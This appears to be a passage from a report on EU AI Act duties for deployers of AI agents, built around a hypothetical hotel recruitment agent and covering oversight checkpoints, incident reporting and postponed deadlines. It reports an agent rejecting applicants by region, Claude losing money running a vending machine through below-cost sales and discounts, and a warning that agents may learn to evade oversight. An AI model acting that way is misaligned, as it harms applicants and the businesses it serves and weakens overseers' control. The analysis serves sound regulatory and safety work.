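| Software company | Start investigating, and take corrective action at once if it has reason to think the agent breaches the Act. Report a serious incident as soon as the agent is reasonably likely to be the cause |
| Austrian authority | Receive the notices. It has seven days from the provider's report of a serious incident to take appropriate measures |

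The phrase "without undue delay" may allow the hotel a few hours to check its figures before it writes to the authority. The hotel can suspend the agent before it finishes checking, because staff can read the applications in the meantime.

Whether this is a serious incident depends on which law the rejections broke. EU law prohibits employers from discriminating by ethnic origin, or by nationality against workers from other member states, but it does not generally prohibit discriminating by region. Most people from eastern Slovakia are Slovak citizens, so the hotel may well have broken the rule on nationality. If the agent had rejected Austrians from Tyrol instead, the answer would be less clear. The hotel may need a lawyer to settle this, but it should suspend the agent first.

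The manager can then test a separate copy of the agent. She takes ten of the rejected applications, changes only the details that show each applicant's region, and runs them again. If the copy accepts most of them, the region was very probably the reason for the rejections. Before anyone edits the instructions or updates the model, the hotel should save the versions that were in use, or the software company may be unable to find out what happened.

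If the hotel had forgotten to forbid selection by region, this would be a specification fault, not a deviation. The first day would look the same, but the hotel could fix the agent by adding the rule. After a deviation, the hotel should not restart the agent if it has only reworded the instructions.

Article 26 doesn't require the hotel to tell the 57 applicants about the fault or to reconsider them, but the hotel's staff should reread their applications that week, while the jobs are still open. Nannini and colleagues note that EU data protection law has its own rules on automated decisions, which may give the applicants another way to challenge the result.

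### Reading and halting an agent in time

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act makes assumptions that don't suit agents: that a system has clear limits at launch, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party has a clearly defined role. It also finds the oversight rules ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people. Article 14 assumes that someone can interpret what the system is doing and interrupt it in time, but an agent might reject 60 people in a minute, for reasons spread over hundreds of steps that nobody reads.

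The paper's opening example is an office vending machine that the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run for a month. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the business lost money. No single output caused the loss, so a person with a stop button who reviewed each sale separately might never have pressed it.

Nannini and colleagues also warn that training may teach an agent to evade oversight, and that its behaviour may drift after launch. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements. Providers should keep such an agent off the EU market until they have solved the problem.

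They advise providers to start with a complete list of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They also want permissions enforced outside the language model. For example, a payment service can enforce a refund limit. *Regulating AI Agents* focuses more on regulators and argues that they lack the tools to oversee agents and intervene when necessary, because existing mechanisms provide only intermittent checks.

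The criticism applies most to plans that rely on a person watching live, since people tire and skim. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to read every step as it happens. The hotel's agent could hold its rejection emails overnight. In the morning, a program would compare rejection rates across regions, and the manager would read a sample before releasing the emails. She could stop a bad batch without following the agent's reasoning. This works because applicants can wait a day for an answer. Where an agent must act at once, the deployer has to rely more on limiting what it can do.

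### The postponed dates and the missing guidance

Article 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Annex III areas, such as recruitment agents, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of EU product law, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*. Until December 2027, a hotel in Vienna has no duty under Article 26 to suspend its recruitment agent, though employment law already forbids the hotel to discriminate.

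The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives an earlier date, 2 August 2026, for reporting serious incidents. The reporting requirement will probably have little effect before December 2027, because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the main rules for those.

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late, according to the Omnibus (European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)). Providers need these standards to turn a phrase like "effectively overseen" into something they can build and test. Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight had not yet reached public consultation, and the standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of the year. The EU's AI Office had not published any guidance specifically on agents.

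Other guidance is late or incomplete too. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025, but it published a draft for comment that September. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that also makes providers, and to some extent users, accountable. The Omnibus replaced a compulsory template for the provider's monitoring plan with guidance due by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Providers of recruitment agents would then have three months to apply that guidance before the rules take effect. VDE, a German technology association, expected the Commission to publish guidelines on some of the deployers' duties in 2026.

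### Singapore's voluntary framework

The 2026 framework from Singapore's IMDA is voluntary, but it is designed specifically for agents. A business can use it for any agent, including the refund agent that the EU's high-risk rules don't cover. It calls for human approval only at significant checkpoints, which is more realistic than relying on someone to watch the agent live.

The hotel could use such a checkpoint for its oversight under Article 26 by having the manager approve each batch of rejections. Once Article 26 applies, if she noticed the pattern in the Slovak applications, the hotel would have to suspend the agent and tell the software company and the Austrian authority. The Singapore framework would not legally require the hotel to do anything.
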